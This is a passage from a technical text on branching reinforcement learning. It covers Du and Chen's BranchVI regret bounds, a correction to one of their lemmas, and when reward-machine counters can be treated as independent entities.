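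Constant noise can also make estimates too low, because the target uses the smallest entry for each new entity, and the smallest of several noisy entries is on average lower than the smallest true value. This could explain part of the error on protein, but so could starting with low table values and training too little. Learning rates that decrease as the theorem requires would remove the constant noise but slow later learning.

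### Regret on a tree of fixed depth

*Branching Reinforcement Learning* (Du and Chen, 2022) proves regret bounds for a branching model that stops after H layers. One application is a shopping site where a customer may click on several categories. Each click opens a list of subcategories, and so on down to the products.

In every state, the agent chooses m out of N base actions. Base action a succeeds, or triggers, with probability q(s,a). If it does, the agent receives a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and a new state appears in the next layer. Otherwise that branch ends. With m = 2 and 20 layers, the tree can contain more than a million states, but its value is again a sum:

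Q_h(s,A) = Σ q(s,a) [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′) ],

where the first sum runs over the m base actions in A.

Du and Chen's optimistic learning algorithm, BranchVI, uses this sum to avoid comparing every possible selection. It computes one number for each base action and picks the m actions with the highest total. To choose 10 out of 100 actions, it computes 100 numbers per state instead of comparing 17 trillion combinations.

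Their main condition is that no trigger probability exceeds 1/m, so each state leaves at most one new state on average. This is the same threshold as p = ½ for H, which leaves two entities at a time. An average of exactly one is harmless here because the tree stops after H layers, so the expected number of states is at most H. If trigger probabilities can reach some q̄ above 1/m, any algorithm has a regret on some task of at least order

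[ mq̄((mq̄)^(H−1) − 1) / (mq̄ − 1) ] · √(SNK),

where S is the number of states and K the number of episodes. For m = 2, q̄ = 0.6 and 50 layers, the factor in brackets is about 45,500. A mistake near the root affects a number of later states that grows exponentially with depth.

Under the condition, Du and Chen state an upper bound on regret of order H√(SNK), up to logarithmic factors, for K ≥ m^H, and a lower bound of the same order. For smaller K, the logarithm in the upper bound can add a factor of up to about H.

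The upper bound relies on a lemma that is false for long episodes. According to the lemma, the square of the number of triggered states has an expected value of at most 3H². The proof treats states on different branches as independent, but they share ancestors. If one state appears, all its ancestors must have appeared, which makes its siblings and cousins more likely too. When all trigger probabilities equal 1/m, the correct value is

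H² + (1 − 1/m) · H(H−1)(2H−1)/6.

For m = 2 and H = 14, this is 605.5, while 3H² is 588, and the gap widens because the correct value grows like H³. The correct value never exceeds H³, so the same argument works with H³ in place of 3H² and gives a leading term of order H^1.5·√(SNK). The regret is still polynomial, but the upper and lower bounds no longer match.

For reward-free exploration, which Lin and Zhang studied with reward machines, Du and Chen give a bound of order

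(H²SN/ε²) · ( log(SN/δ) + SH log m )

on the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy for any reward function r(s,a) with probability 1−δ, apart from further logarithms. The proof uses the same lemma, so for long episodes it needs correcting as well. Their lower bound is of order (H²SN/ε²)·log(1/δ).

The experiment had five regular states, six layers, m = 2, and 10 or 15 base actions. Two of the actions triggered with probability ½ and the rest with probability ¼, and each trigger earned a reward of 1. The best policy earns 6 per episode on average, while one that avoids both of the likelier actions earns just under 1. Over 5,000 episodes and 50 runs, BranchVI had lower regret and ran faster than two methods adapted from ordinary decision processes. With only six layers, the lemma's limit still holds.

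### Reward memory that works like a population

A counter in a reward machine fits the branching model if each unit's contribution to the total doesn't depend on how many other units there are. Suppose a delivery robot's counter records outstanding orders. Each order requires a trip that starts and ends at the depot, takes 10 minutes and brings in 0.2 new orders on average. If x is the expected time to clear an order and all the orders that follow from it, then x = 10 + 0.2x, so x is 12.5 minutes and 40 orders take 500 minutes on average. A Q-table therefore needs only one entry for each pair of order type and action, whatever the count. A stack could also hold the orders, but their sequence wouldn't affect the total.

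The trips have to start and end in the same place because each new entity needs a known starting state. If the robot could finish anywhere, the cost of the next order would depend on where it finished the last one.

The cost of one order also must not depend on the other orders. In the queues that Ayesta and colleagues study, jobs share a server, so each job's waiting time depends on the others. If cost grows with waiting time, a job has no fixed cost, and the learner can't replace the table over queue lengths with one entry per type of job.

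The counter in the A-B-C task fails for a different reason. Without discounting, completing the task has value 1 whether one C or three remain, while three independent entities would have three times the value of one. The reward depends on whether the number of C's matches the earlier number of A's, so no unit of the count produces reward by itself. A letter out of turn also ends the episode for all units, which cannot happen to entities that develop independently. If the machine instead gave a reward of -1 per step until the last C, and the agent made no such mistakes, each further C would add two steps at any count, and this part of the task would fit a branching decision process.

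The battery task in Hahn and colleagues' work on recursion has the same problem. If the target is six steps away, the first five units of charge add no value and the sixth adds the entire reward. A fixed value per unit cannot express this, so the task needs a recursive MDP with several exits.
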